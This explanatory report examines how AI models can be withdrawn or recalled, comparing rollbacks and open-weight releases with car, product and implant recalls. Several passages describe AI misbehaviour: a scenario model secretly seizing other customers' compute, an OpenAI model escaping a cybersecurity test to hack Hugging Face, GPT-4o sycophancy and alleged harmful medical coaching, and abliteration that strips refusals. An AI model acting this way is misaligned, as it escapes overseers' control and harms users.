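Many businesses build products on a version of a model fixed at a particular date, often called a snapshot, so that its behavior won't change unexpectedly. A customer using an older snapshot of GPT-4o would have avoided the sycophantic update. But if the snapshot itself is faulty, rolling back the main version doesn't help that customer, and the developer has to switch off the snapshot too, which may break the customer's product.

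Customers can also choose a model name that always points to the newest version. In March 2025, OpenAI offered developers ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o under such a name and said it planned to release a dated version. It removed the name in February 2026. Wu found in August that the latest dated version of GPT-4o was still from November 2024, so customers who had relied on the newer model had no exact copy to return to.

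OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organizations keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work. This is sensible for an ordinary retirement, but if the old model is dangerous, the developer would have to end that access as well.

Cloud partners can add delay to a rollback. Fable 5 returned to the partners' platforms later than to Anthropic's own, and a similar delay in withdrawing a dangerous model would leave it running. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep records of who hosts each model and require partners by contract to carry out corrections.

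Some customers can't safely lose the service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on a fallback with them in advance, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, also includes manual operation and reduced service in its requirements for incident response. A fallback needs enough capacity, too. If a model sorts 2,000 emergency messages an hour and the staff can read 300, they can replace only 15% of its work, so someone has to decide beforehand which messages they read first.

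The developer could instead keep the model running for approved customers. This works if the danger is misuse by other people, but it doesn't fix a fault in the model, and attackers may break into the approved accounts. For some tasks no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer.

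An older version may be open to a jailbreak that the developer has since fixed, or it may share the fault that prompted the rollback. Before restoring it, the developer should test it against current attacks and check it for the new failure. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

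Users also need to know about a correction. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic released Fable 5 with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, then reversed the policy within a day or so after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage." A researcher who gets poor results from a secretly limited model may wrongly conclude that an idea has failed. Anthropic's later cybersecurity filter notifies users when it blocks a request. Hiding a restriction from a suspected attacker can be justified while investigators watch them, but that doesn't justify hiding it from every user.

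### When to restore service

O'Brien and colleagues call for an "extremely high bar" before a developer restores a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, with outside testers involved if possible. For serious faults, reasonable conditions would be:

- The developer can reproduce the failure and explain it.
- The repair works on the original cases and on new variations that the repair team has not seen.
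- The repair has not created a worse problem elsewhere.
- Monitoring would detect the failure if it returned, and the rollback is ready to use again.
- Someone who doesn't answer for the product's revenue has approved the return.

The second condition can require a lot of testing. Suppose the faulty version failed in 1 of every 10,000 relevant conversations. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30,000 test conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the repaired version's failure rate is below the old one. To show a tenfold improvement, it would need 300,000. Replaying conversations that failed before takes far fewer tests but provides less evidence about new conversations. Returning the repaired version to service gradually, starting with a small share of users, can supply some of that evidence.

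If the developer can't find the cause or a reliable repair, O'Brien and colleagues suggest retiring the model permanently. They also recommend that the developer notify safety-critical customers of an incident first, and later review why earlier checks missed the problem.

### What switching off does not undo

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because a developer can withdraw the model but not the output people already have. In October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle woman sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, 2026). She was found dead on February 14 (Cara, *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice*, 2026), the day after GPT-4o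 was removed from ChatGPT. Whether or not the allegations are true, retiring a model does not withdraw a plan that someone is already following.

A developer that keeps conversations could search them for similar advice and warn the people who received it. It couldn't do this for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. A warning also wouldn't stop a recipient who wants to cause harm, and closing that person's account would be too late if they had already circulated a pathogen design from the model.

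Code also remains in use. When Anthropic corrected Claude Code in April 2026, the programs that users had written with it during the previous weeks did not change, so users would have to find and fix any errors themselves.

Agents leave further traces because they act on other systems. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends restoring an agent's memory from a saved copy and reversing its outside actions with new ones, such as refunding a mistaken payment. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. The developer should identify these before releasing an update and control them more strictly.

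Rivals may also have trained their own models on the withdrawn model's answers. Those models keep some of the original's abilities, and perhaps its faults, after it goes offline. The original developer can sue the rivals or block their accounts, but it can't change their models' weights.

If a model's weights are stolen, the developer loses almost all control over the model. O'Brien and colleagues count such theft among the irreversible events that may justify an automatic response, because a person might react too late. Shutting down the hosted version after a theft would cut off legitimate users but would not prevent the thief from running the model.

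## How much of a recalled product comes back

A carmaker that discovers a faulty airbag has to find the car's owner and persuade them to bring the car in. The developer of an open-weight model would similarly have to persuade users to delete or replace their copies. American regulators have counted for years how many car owners respond.

### How regulators count a completed recall

The US road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), handles about 1,000 new recalls a year. The recall completion rate, as NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) defines it, is

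vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

Cars that a mechanic inspected and found not to need the repair count as remedied. The denominator leaves out scrapped cars because they endanger nobody, and counting them would make the recall look worse than it was. But it also leaves out cars that are "otherwise unavailable", which seems to include those whose owners the maker couldn't reach, and some of those are still on the road.

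Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 500 and learns that 100 have been scrapped. The completion rate leaves out the scrapped cars, so it is 500/900, or 56%. If the maker also excludes 200 cars because letters to their owners came back undelivered, the rate rises to 500/700, or 71%, although no more cars have been repaired.

NHTSA combines completion rates from several recalls by weighting each recall by its number of vehicles. Its example is two Fiat Chrysler recalls in 2020, one of roughly 700 vehicles with 100% completion and one of roughly 3,000 with 86%. The company fixed 700 + 2,580 = 3,280 of 3,700 vehicles, or 89%. A simple average of the two rates would give 93%.

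### What NHTSA found

The 2025 study covers 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks issued from 2010 to 2022. NHTSA took each figure from the fifth quarterly report after the repair became available, to compare all the recalls at the same stage. Waiting for later reports may change the figures little. In a recent Toyota recall of 1,716 vehicles, the company had remedied 660 by its first report, 1,359 by its fifth and only 30 more by its sixth (NHTSA, 2026).

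The completion rate for the major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022 was 62.1%, so nearly four in ten recalled vehicles still had the fault more than a year after their owners could have had it fixed for free. The rate depended heavily on the vehicles' age and how soon the repair was available.

| Recalls | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Oldest vehicle 0–3 years old | 84.1% |
| Oldest vehicle 4–9 years old | 62.6% |
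| Oldest vehicle 10 or more years old | 34.2% |
| Repair available within 60 days of the maker's report to NHTSA | About 67% |
| Repair not available until a year after that report | About 45% |

The figure for the oldest group is probably too high for cars that are ten years old. Makers don't tell NHTSA how many vehicles of each age they have repaired, so the agency classifies a whole recall by its oldest vehicle, and a recall in this group may include many newer cars. The size of the effect of delay is also uncertain. Another edition of the same study, NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), gives the two rates as about 80% and 50%.

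Subaru had the highest completion rate over the five years, above 80%, and BMW the lowest, at 49.0%. These rankings are a poor measure of how hard each company tried. Mercedes-Benz completed 24.5% of its repairs for 2019 recalls and 90.3% for 2020 recalls. It probably recalled different kinds of cars, for different faults, rather than improving that much in a year. NHTSA warns against concluding that any manufacturer truly did better than another.

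The agency also admits that it can't verify the makers' counts, has no data on owners' incomes or where they live, and doesn't grade recalls by how dangerous the fault is. A statistical model using only vehicle age, manufacturer and delay came within ten percentage points of the true rate for 61% of recalls. For the rest, something NHTSA doesn't measure presumably mattered more than those three factors.

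### The Takata airbags

The largest car recall in history was for airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata. After years of heat and humidity, an inflator can explode in a crash and spray metal into the car. The defect has killed at least 28 people in the United States, according to NHTSA figures cited by Digital Dealer.

Repairs of Takata airbags were slow at first because manufacturers needed tens of millions of replacement parts. By October 2015 they had fixed 22.5% of the 23.4 million airbags then under recall (*Takata Recall Update*). Two years later, 36% of 31.5 million affected vehicles had new inflators (Insurance Journal, 2017). The recall kept growing, but the repair rate eventually reached almost 80%, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

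Getting these cars repaired took far more effort than an ordinary recall. NHTSA ordered manufacturers to repair the most dangerous cars first, and the manufacturers contacted owners at least once a month by letter, phone, email and social media. NHTSA reported at the end of 2018 that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a "do not drive" warning had risen from 6% in January to 82% in October. But Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord recalled in 2011, and the owner never had it repaired. The car later crashed in Kentucky (Insurance Journal (2022)).

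Australia apparently did much better. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) credits it with 99.9% completion after the authorities there refused to register unrepaired cars. But the Australian consumer regulator's own announcement, ACCC's *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall*, explains that the figure includes about 312,000 cars, out of 3.06 million, whose airbags nobody had replaced. The rate depends on which of them the regulator counts:

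| Counting rule | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| Replaced airbags only, as a share of all 3.06 million cars | About 90% |
| The same, leaving out cars written off, stolen or unregistered for over two years | About 97% |
| Counting those cars as complete, along with owners who did not respond or could not be found | 99.9% |

The middle figure is the fairest measure of the danger left on the road, and it is still excellent. About 99,000 owners had either ignored repeated notices or could not be found. The American figures have the same weakness, since manufacturers classed up to 30% of vehicles in the Takata recalls as unreachable.

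### Cheap products

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees American recalls of toys, furniture and household appliances. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 closed cases. That rate includes unsold stock held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, so it only looks as good as the rate for cars. If a company recalls 100,000 heaters, secures all 60,000 still in warehouses and gets back 5,000 of the 40,000 it has sold, it has corrected 65% of the total but only 12.5% of the heaters in people's homes.

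Estimates for products that people have already bought are much lower. The nonprofit Kids in Danger found that owners had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the children's products recalled in 2022, WHIO-TV reported. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate of 6% to 10% for recalled products in general.

All these numbers are uncertain. Only 36% of the progress reports that companies had to file were good enough for Kids in Danger to use, according to 6abc's *Nonprofit dedicated to protecting children releases report on recall effectiveness*. If the companies with the worst results also kept the worst records, 22% is too high. It could also be too low, because CPSC divides by every product recalled, including those already thrown away. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears of the recall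 may throw the toy away, which removes the danger but isn't counted in the correction rate.

The formula works even less well for medicines and implants. A swallowed tablet drops out of the denominator, as a scrapped car does, even though it may already have harmed the patient. If removing a faulty implant is riskier than leaving it in, a low completion rate could be the right result.

### Why owners don't respond

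Many owners never hear about the recall. Dealers usually know who bought a car new, but they lose track as it changes hands. According to NHTSA, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address every year. At 30% a year, a mailing list that was never updated would have the right address for only about a third of these vehicles after three years. In one pilot study, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the registration records were wrong.

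Some owners who receive a recall letter misjudge the danger. In interviews, many owners of cars with Takata airbags said they thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would protect them. Some thought the letter was a scam or a sales pitch. Notices with words like "kill" and "explode" worked better than those that called the part "defective".

A free repair also takes time. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not having the work done, and only half were willing to travel up to 10 miles for it. Someone who needs their van for work loses a day's income. Posting back a cheap product may be more trouble than it is worth. CPSC acknowledges that some people decide the risk is small and knowingly keep using the product.

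### What raises the rate

Manufacturers and NHTSA have tried many ways of reaching owners, mostly during the Takata recalls:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Letters from state motor-vehicle departments | Two to three times the repairs from manufacturers' notices alone |
| Emails from a Virginia toll-road operator | Eight to ten times the completion rate of other outreach |
| Joint letters from a manufacturer and an insurer | 350% higher completion than the manufacturer's usual letters |
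| Repairs at an auction house | About 90% of the cars with open recalls that passed through |
| Mechanics who go to the owner | 31% of one manufacturer's monthly repairs |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. If an ordinary letter leads 1% of owners to act, a 350% increase raises that to 4.5%. NHTSA also concedes a lack of scholarly research on which vehicle recall messages change owners' behavior. Four states told owners about 9.5 million open recalls at vehicle registration or inspection, and owners completed nearly 2 million of the repairs, or about 21%, though some would have done so anyway.

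Compelling owners to respond to a recall is the stronger tool. Germany withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore one. American federal law doesn't require private owners to have recalled cars repaired, and NHTSA points out that a registration ban would hurt poorer households most, since they tend to own older cars.

Carmakers can fix some software faults with an over-the-air (wireless) update. The owner doesn't have to visit a dealer, and the maker doesn't need spare parts or a current address. NHTSA officials told GAO that these recalls have very high completion rates, though GAO gives no figure. They were a small but growing share of all recalls in 2024. An update can't replace an exploding airbag inflator, and it won't reach a car that has lost its connection.

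### A completion rate for models

The same measure can be defined for an AI model:

completion rate = copies deleted or replaced because of the recall / (copies distributed − copies no longer in use).

A copy here means a set of the model's weights that someone can run. A derivative model should count as a copy if it still has the fault. The result depends mostly on who holds the copies:

| Form of release | Can anyone count the copies in use? | Who has to act | Likely completion rate |
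|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Yes | The developer | Close to 100%, often within a day |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | Yes, from the partner's records | The developer and the partner | Close to 100%, after any delay at the partner |
| Weights given to selected parties | Partly, from contracts and records | Every recipient | High if the recipients keep track of their copies and cooperate |
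| Weights published | No | Every user | Unknown |

A developer can recall a hosted model remotely, much as a carmaker can fix a car with an over-the-air update, but without having to reach a device in the user's possession. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, users didn't have to do anything. The recall rate falls below 100% only if the developer forgets a copy, such as an old snapshot that some business customers still use.

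Weights shared under contract are more like new cars, because the developer knows who received them. Suppose a developer gave a model to 200 laboratories, 20 of which deleted it before the recall. If 150 confirm deleting or replacing it after the recall and 30 don't answer, the completion rate is 150/180, or 83%. A developer that excluded the 30 as unreachable, as carmakers may do, could report 100%. A laboratory's confirmation is also weaker evidence than a mechanic's record, because a forgotten backup or a former employee's laptop may still hold the file. The contract should therefore require recipients to log every copy they make.

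Nobody knows how many copies of a model's published weights are in use, so nobody can calculate what share of them a recall has replaced. If users confirm that they have replaced 10,000 copies, the share is 50% if 20,000 were in use and 2% if 500,000 were. Download counts can't show which total is closer.

The denominator can also grow after a recall, because people can keep copying a model, unlike Takata's inflators. If users delete 600 of 1,000 copies and people then make another 1,000 from the remaining 400, the completion rate falls from 60% to 30%. Someone who deleted the faulty version can also download it again from another site.

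Copies also differ in importance much more than cars do. Ten companies that run an open-weight model for their customers might account for 90% of its use while holding 1% of the copies. If only those ten install a repaired version, the completion rate is 1% by copies and 90% by use. The rate by use is more useful for judging the response to an accidental fault, such as bad medical advice. These companies are also the easiest users to reach, and in CPSC's experience, direct notice to known buyers works better than other kinds of notice (CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018)). Programs that run models on personal computers could offer repaired versions automatically, though users could decline them or keep the old file.

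Both ways of weighting can mislead when the risk is deliberate misuse. Car owners who skip a recall repair are mostly busy, unaware or unconvinced, and hardly any of them want the defect. But if a model's fault is weak safeguards, some users chose the model because of it. If those users keep 100 of 10,000 copies and everyone else complies, the developer achieves 99% completion without preventing any of the misuse.

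## What can be done after weights are public

Several developers have tried to take back weights that were already public. They could remove the official copy, but other copies were already online or appeared within days.

### Four attempts to take weights back

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved individually. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents, which pass a file between users' computers without a central server that anyone could switch off. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 project pages, an original and other users' copies of it. The notice didn't affect the torrents, because GitHub doesn't run them.

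Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024. Its researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had downloaded it by then and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for publishing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

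The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years when its creator, Runway, removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. The model's training data came from LAION-5B, a collection in which *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of old research models. The model had more than 6 million downloads in the month before, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). It remained on Civitai, a rival site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Many of the 6 million downloads were probably made automatically by programs that fetch the model whenever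 they start. Removing the official copy would have broken some of those programs.

In August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, which can generate up to 90 minutes of realistic speech in as many as four voices. It deleted the largest version nine days after publishing it. Microsoft (2025) explained that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". According to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a user published a backup of the code and weights on the day of the deletion, and announced two days later that code for training the model further would follow. Another copy on Hugging Face, made from someone else's copy, still displayed the original model card, in which Microsoft promises to update "this repository" if it learns of undesired behavior. Microsoft can't keep that promise there because it doesn't control the page.

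The WizardLM-2 case suggests that withdrawing a model even a few hours after release is too late if people are eager to try it. Withdrawal may work more often than these cases suggest, though, because journalists and programmers pay attention to popular models. If a developer deleted an obscure model before anyone had copied it, probably nobody wrote about it.

### Removal by hosting platforms

A platform can remove altered versions of a model as well as the original. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorized access to computers or write malicious code. Yet *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that in July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration disables the small part of a model that makes it refuse requests. The count leaves out unlabeled altered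 models and may include several compressed versions of the same model.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 that the person who made it had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". In November, the same person still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face to users who accepted certain conditions. In that person's own tests, this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one version and kept others. If it removed the first because of its advertised purpose, an uploader can avoid removal by rewriting the description.

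A ban on all models without refusals would be easier to enforce but would also affect people with legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied in effect that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that a public download page gives everyone the modified model. Removing these models from a platform is therefore most useful against people who lack the skill or patience to look further.

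Banned models also move to other platforms. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced a ban on models made to generate images of real people and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Hundreds of users organized on Discord to save them and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice helps users of a hosted model prepare, but when the weights are open, it also gives people time to copy them.

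Platforms could share a digital fingerprint of each file they remove, so that other platforms can automatically block identical copies. But changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so this would mostly stop people who re-upload a model without trying to disguise it.

### Tracing derivative models

A developer that wants to warn people about a faulty model also has to find the models others built from it. Uploaders often name the original, but they don't have to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test that don't depend on the uploader's honesty.

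One option is to look for a watermark. The developer adds it before release by hiding a pattern in the weights or training the model to respond to a secret prompt in an unusual way. Current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as further training, merging or compression.

Another way to identify a model's derivatives is to compare the weights directly. Further training usually changes most of the weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. A statistical test can show whether two models were trained independently. This requires no preparation by the developer, so it also works on models that are already public.

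Comparing two models takes little computing power, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. A developer recalling one model needs fewer, because it only has to compare each upload with that model. If users upload 2,000 models a day, it has to run 2,000 comparisons a day.

These tests don't yet work well for models merged from several parents. They also work poorly on distilled models, because a model trained on another model's answers doesn't inherit its weights. Someone may disguise a model's origin, and outsiders can't test a derivative that its maker never publishes.

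Few developers seem to have prepared for tracing. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of 16 models and model families that were among the most downloaded or known for their use in deepfakes. They found no mention of a method of tracing for safety purposes, even for OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version had over 3 million downloads a month. Some developers may have such methods and not report them.

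### Notices to companies that run the model

A developer may not know which businesses run its open-weight model for customers. OctoAI, one such business, had begun offering WizardLM-2 by the time Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then ran its own tests for toxic output, which it describes in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. It had listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the model WizardLM-2 was based on, so someone searching its catalog for "WizardLM" could have missed it. A useful withdrawal notice would therefore include the files' fingerprints and the names of known derivatives.

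Even a willing company may need time to switch to a repaired model. Tse and colleagues point out that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. A business that has adapted the faulty model to its own work would have to adapt the repaired version too, and test it again. One flaw can also affect many products, because a few base models underlie a large share of applications. This concentration also helps the developer, because a notice to the makers of the most popular derivatives may indirectly reach many other users.

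### Refusal by cloud hosts and app stores

Cloud hosts can go further and refuse to run a dangerous model, or run it only behind filters. Much of the use of open-weight models may go through these hosts. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. These figures cover only one marketplace and do not measure private use.

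American companies also have some influence over distribution. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, an American company. An American regulator that can't compel a Chinese developer to withdraw a model could still ask Hugging Face to remove it, although the developer could offer the files elsewhere.

Refusal hinders people defending their computers. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyze the attack with commercial American models. These refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the investigators used a Chinese open-weight model instead. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) advises other companies to set up their own open model before they need it. The advice appeared on Hugging Face, which benefits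 when people use open models, but the problem was real. Hosts could reduce the problem by giving verified security teams access to models that they refuse to other customers.

App stores can reject an app that turns photographs of clothed people into nude images, even if its maker has hidden which model it uses. Researchers at the analysis firm Graphika found dozens of such "undressing" services in 2023, many of them built on open image generators. IEEE Spectrum noted that people could find these services through Google and pay by credit card, and called on search engines and payment companies to act. Civitai's policy change suggests that payment companies have influence. App stores, search engines and payment companies can't stop someone who makes these images at home with a free program.

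### A safer successor

A developer can also publish a safer model that users prefer to the old one. This is more likely to work when the problem is an accidental fault than when it is weak safeguards.

Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion 1.5, said it had put robust safeguards against child abuse images into its later models. Hugging Face encouraged people to use a variant called Safe Stable Diffusion, which suppresses inappropriate images. Version 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face until Runway removed it. Some users wanted its weak filters, but others had probably built software around it and saw no reason to change.

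Judging by downloads, Microsoft had more success with VibeVoice. In December 2025 it released a smaller, faster model that supplies voices in a prepared format. Users who want a different voice have to contact the company, which Microsoft (2025) says is meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page lists 649,000 downloads for this model and 35,100 for an older one that is still available. But the new model is designed for live speech, so it may have attracted different users instead of replacing the old one. The comparison also leaves out unofficial copies of the large version Microsoft deleted, and someone who wants to imitate a particular person's voice would look for those.

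### Action against particular misusers

Police and victims can pursue the person who used a model to commit fraud or make abuse images. They often don't have to prove which model was used, because the fraud is illegal regardless of the model. This avoids having to trace derivatives and doesn't burden lawful users.

The threat of punishment works best when the offender can be identified, is within reach of the courts and fears being punished. A student who makes fake nude pictures of classmates may meet all three conditions, while an anonymous fraudster abroad may meet none. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that terrorists may also fear retaliation less than governments do. Punishment afterward is a poor substitute for preventing an attack that could kill thousands.

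### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Bernardi and colleagues define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an existing AI capability without changing how widely it has spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: a developer creates the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Filters and limits on access work at the first two stages, while adaptation works at the last three and so is still possible after the weights are public.

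Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make this dangerous use harder by keeping staff's contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to recognize such emails and requiring a second person's approval to open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by placing false documents among the real ones, a form of remedy. If each of these three kinds of measure halved the remaining harm, only an eighth would be left.

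They also propose that society continually assess the risks, choose and carry out responses, and measure whether they worked. AI-assisted cyberattacks are an early test of this approach. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

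Less than six months later, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but the US government's testers at CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 highly capable at cyberattacks.

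The months of warning were valuable, but someone still has to write a patch for each vulnerability found, and the owners of the affected machines have to install it. Some owners will ignore the patch, as some ignore product recalls. The attacks in Anthropic's test used known flaws in web browsers, so they would mainly threaten people who had not updated.

An organization can be open to attack even when most of its computers are patched. Suppose an office has 50 computers, each with an independent 5% chance of lacking a patch. The chance that at least one is open to attack is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. In practice, one department often updates all the machines together, so the risk is concentrated in offices where that department forgets. Either way, organizations also need to limit what an attacker can reach from one computer, and to keep backups. For critical services, Bernardi and colleagues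 suggest backup power in hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the electricity grid.

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had seen no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.AI published the model. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the defenses worked, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and a skilled intruder may stay hidden for months.

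Defenders got their head start because a hosted model reached this level first and its developer restricted access. If an open-weight model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release partly because it gives society time to adapt.

For other harms, the defenses have different gaps:

| Defense | What it can block | What gets past it |
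|---|---|---|
| Software patches | Attacks on flaws that defenders have found and fixed | Undiscovered flaws, and machines that nobody updates |
| DNA synthesis screening | Orders for DNA resembling known pathogens or toxins | Orders to suppliers that don't screen, and sequences the software doesn't recognize |
| Matching against known abuse images | Copies of images that investigators have already catalogued | New images, until someone finds and catalogues them |
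| Classifiers for new abuse images | Images that look like abuse but match nothing on file | Images the classifier misjudges, and files it never sees |

DNA screening is promising because a person with a model's instructions for a pathogen may still need to buy genetic material. But if companies with 90% of the market screen their orders, they may stop far less than 90% of deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

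Image matching converts each picture into a short code that stays nearly the same after someone resizes or compresses it. Thiel used this method to find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B. It was designed for photographs that offenders share repeatedly, but an image generator can produce thousands of new ones. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that handles reports of child sexual abuse images, examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. People had to review those images before matching could stop further copies. Matching also comes too late for a real child whose face appears in an image that is already circulating.

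### Faulty implants that stay in the body

Some recalled medical products also remain in use. In October 2007, the device maker Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart, because some had fractured. A broken lead can cause painful, unnecessary shocks or prevent a lifesaving one. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of these leads worldwide.

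Doctors left most of the working defibrillator leads in place because tissue grows around a lead, and pulling it out can tear a vein or the heart. Suppose a lead has a 3% chance of breaking over the next few years, one break in 50 is fatal, and one removal in 300 is fatal. Leaving it in carries a 0.06% risk of death, compared with 0.33% for removing it. Removal may be the better choice for a patient who depends on the device for every heartbeat, or who already needs surgery for another reason. Doctors checked patients more often and adjusted their defibrillator settings, and Medtronic later provided software that sounded an alarm at early signs of a break.

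Manufacturers of some medical implants keep records that help them trace patients. No equivalent registry exists for people who hold a model's weights. A platform can require users to accept conditions before downloading, which leaves a list of accounts, but the list doesn't include people who get the weights by torrent or from someone else. A voluntary registry would still be useful for hospitals, banks and hosting companies that want to hear about faults, though it would do little about deliberate misuse.

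Safety advisories are easier to adapt to AI models. A developer can announce which versions are faulty, which derivatives share the problem, how to check for it and what to do until a repair is ready. A business can also add a filter around a faulty model without replacing the weights, which is roughly comparable to the Sprint Fidelis alarm.

Models also need long follow-up. Unlike a heart lead, which becomes more likely to break as it ages, a model's weights don't change, but the software around them improves. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this software, called a "harness", which lets a model act on its own. Developers and government testers should keep retesting widely used open-weight models with current tools, even after newer models have replaced them.

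Deciding whether to leave an implanted lead in place also differs from deciding whether to keep a copy of a model's weights. A patient and a doctor can weigh the risks of removing the lead, and the patient bears most of the danger of keeping it. Deleting the weights is safe, but the person who would have to delete them may want to use them against someone else.

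## Deciding before release when there is no way back

A developer that can't recall a model has to settle most safety questions before it publishes the weights. Economists have studied irreversible decisions like this since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed choices such as whether to clear an old forest. An owner who waits can still clear the forest next year, but can't put it back once it's cleared. If people will know more next year about what the forest is worth, waiting has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. It exists even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

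### What the power to withdraw is worth

Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 150 units of harm per period. People learn whether it is harmful only after release, by the end of the first period.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Host the model, and withdraw it if harmful | 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | +4 |
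| Publish the weights | −5 | −5 | −10 |

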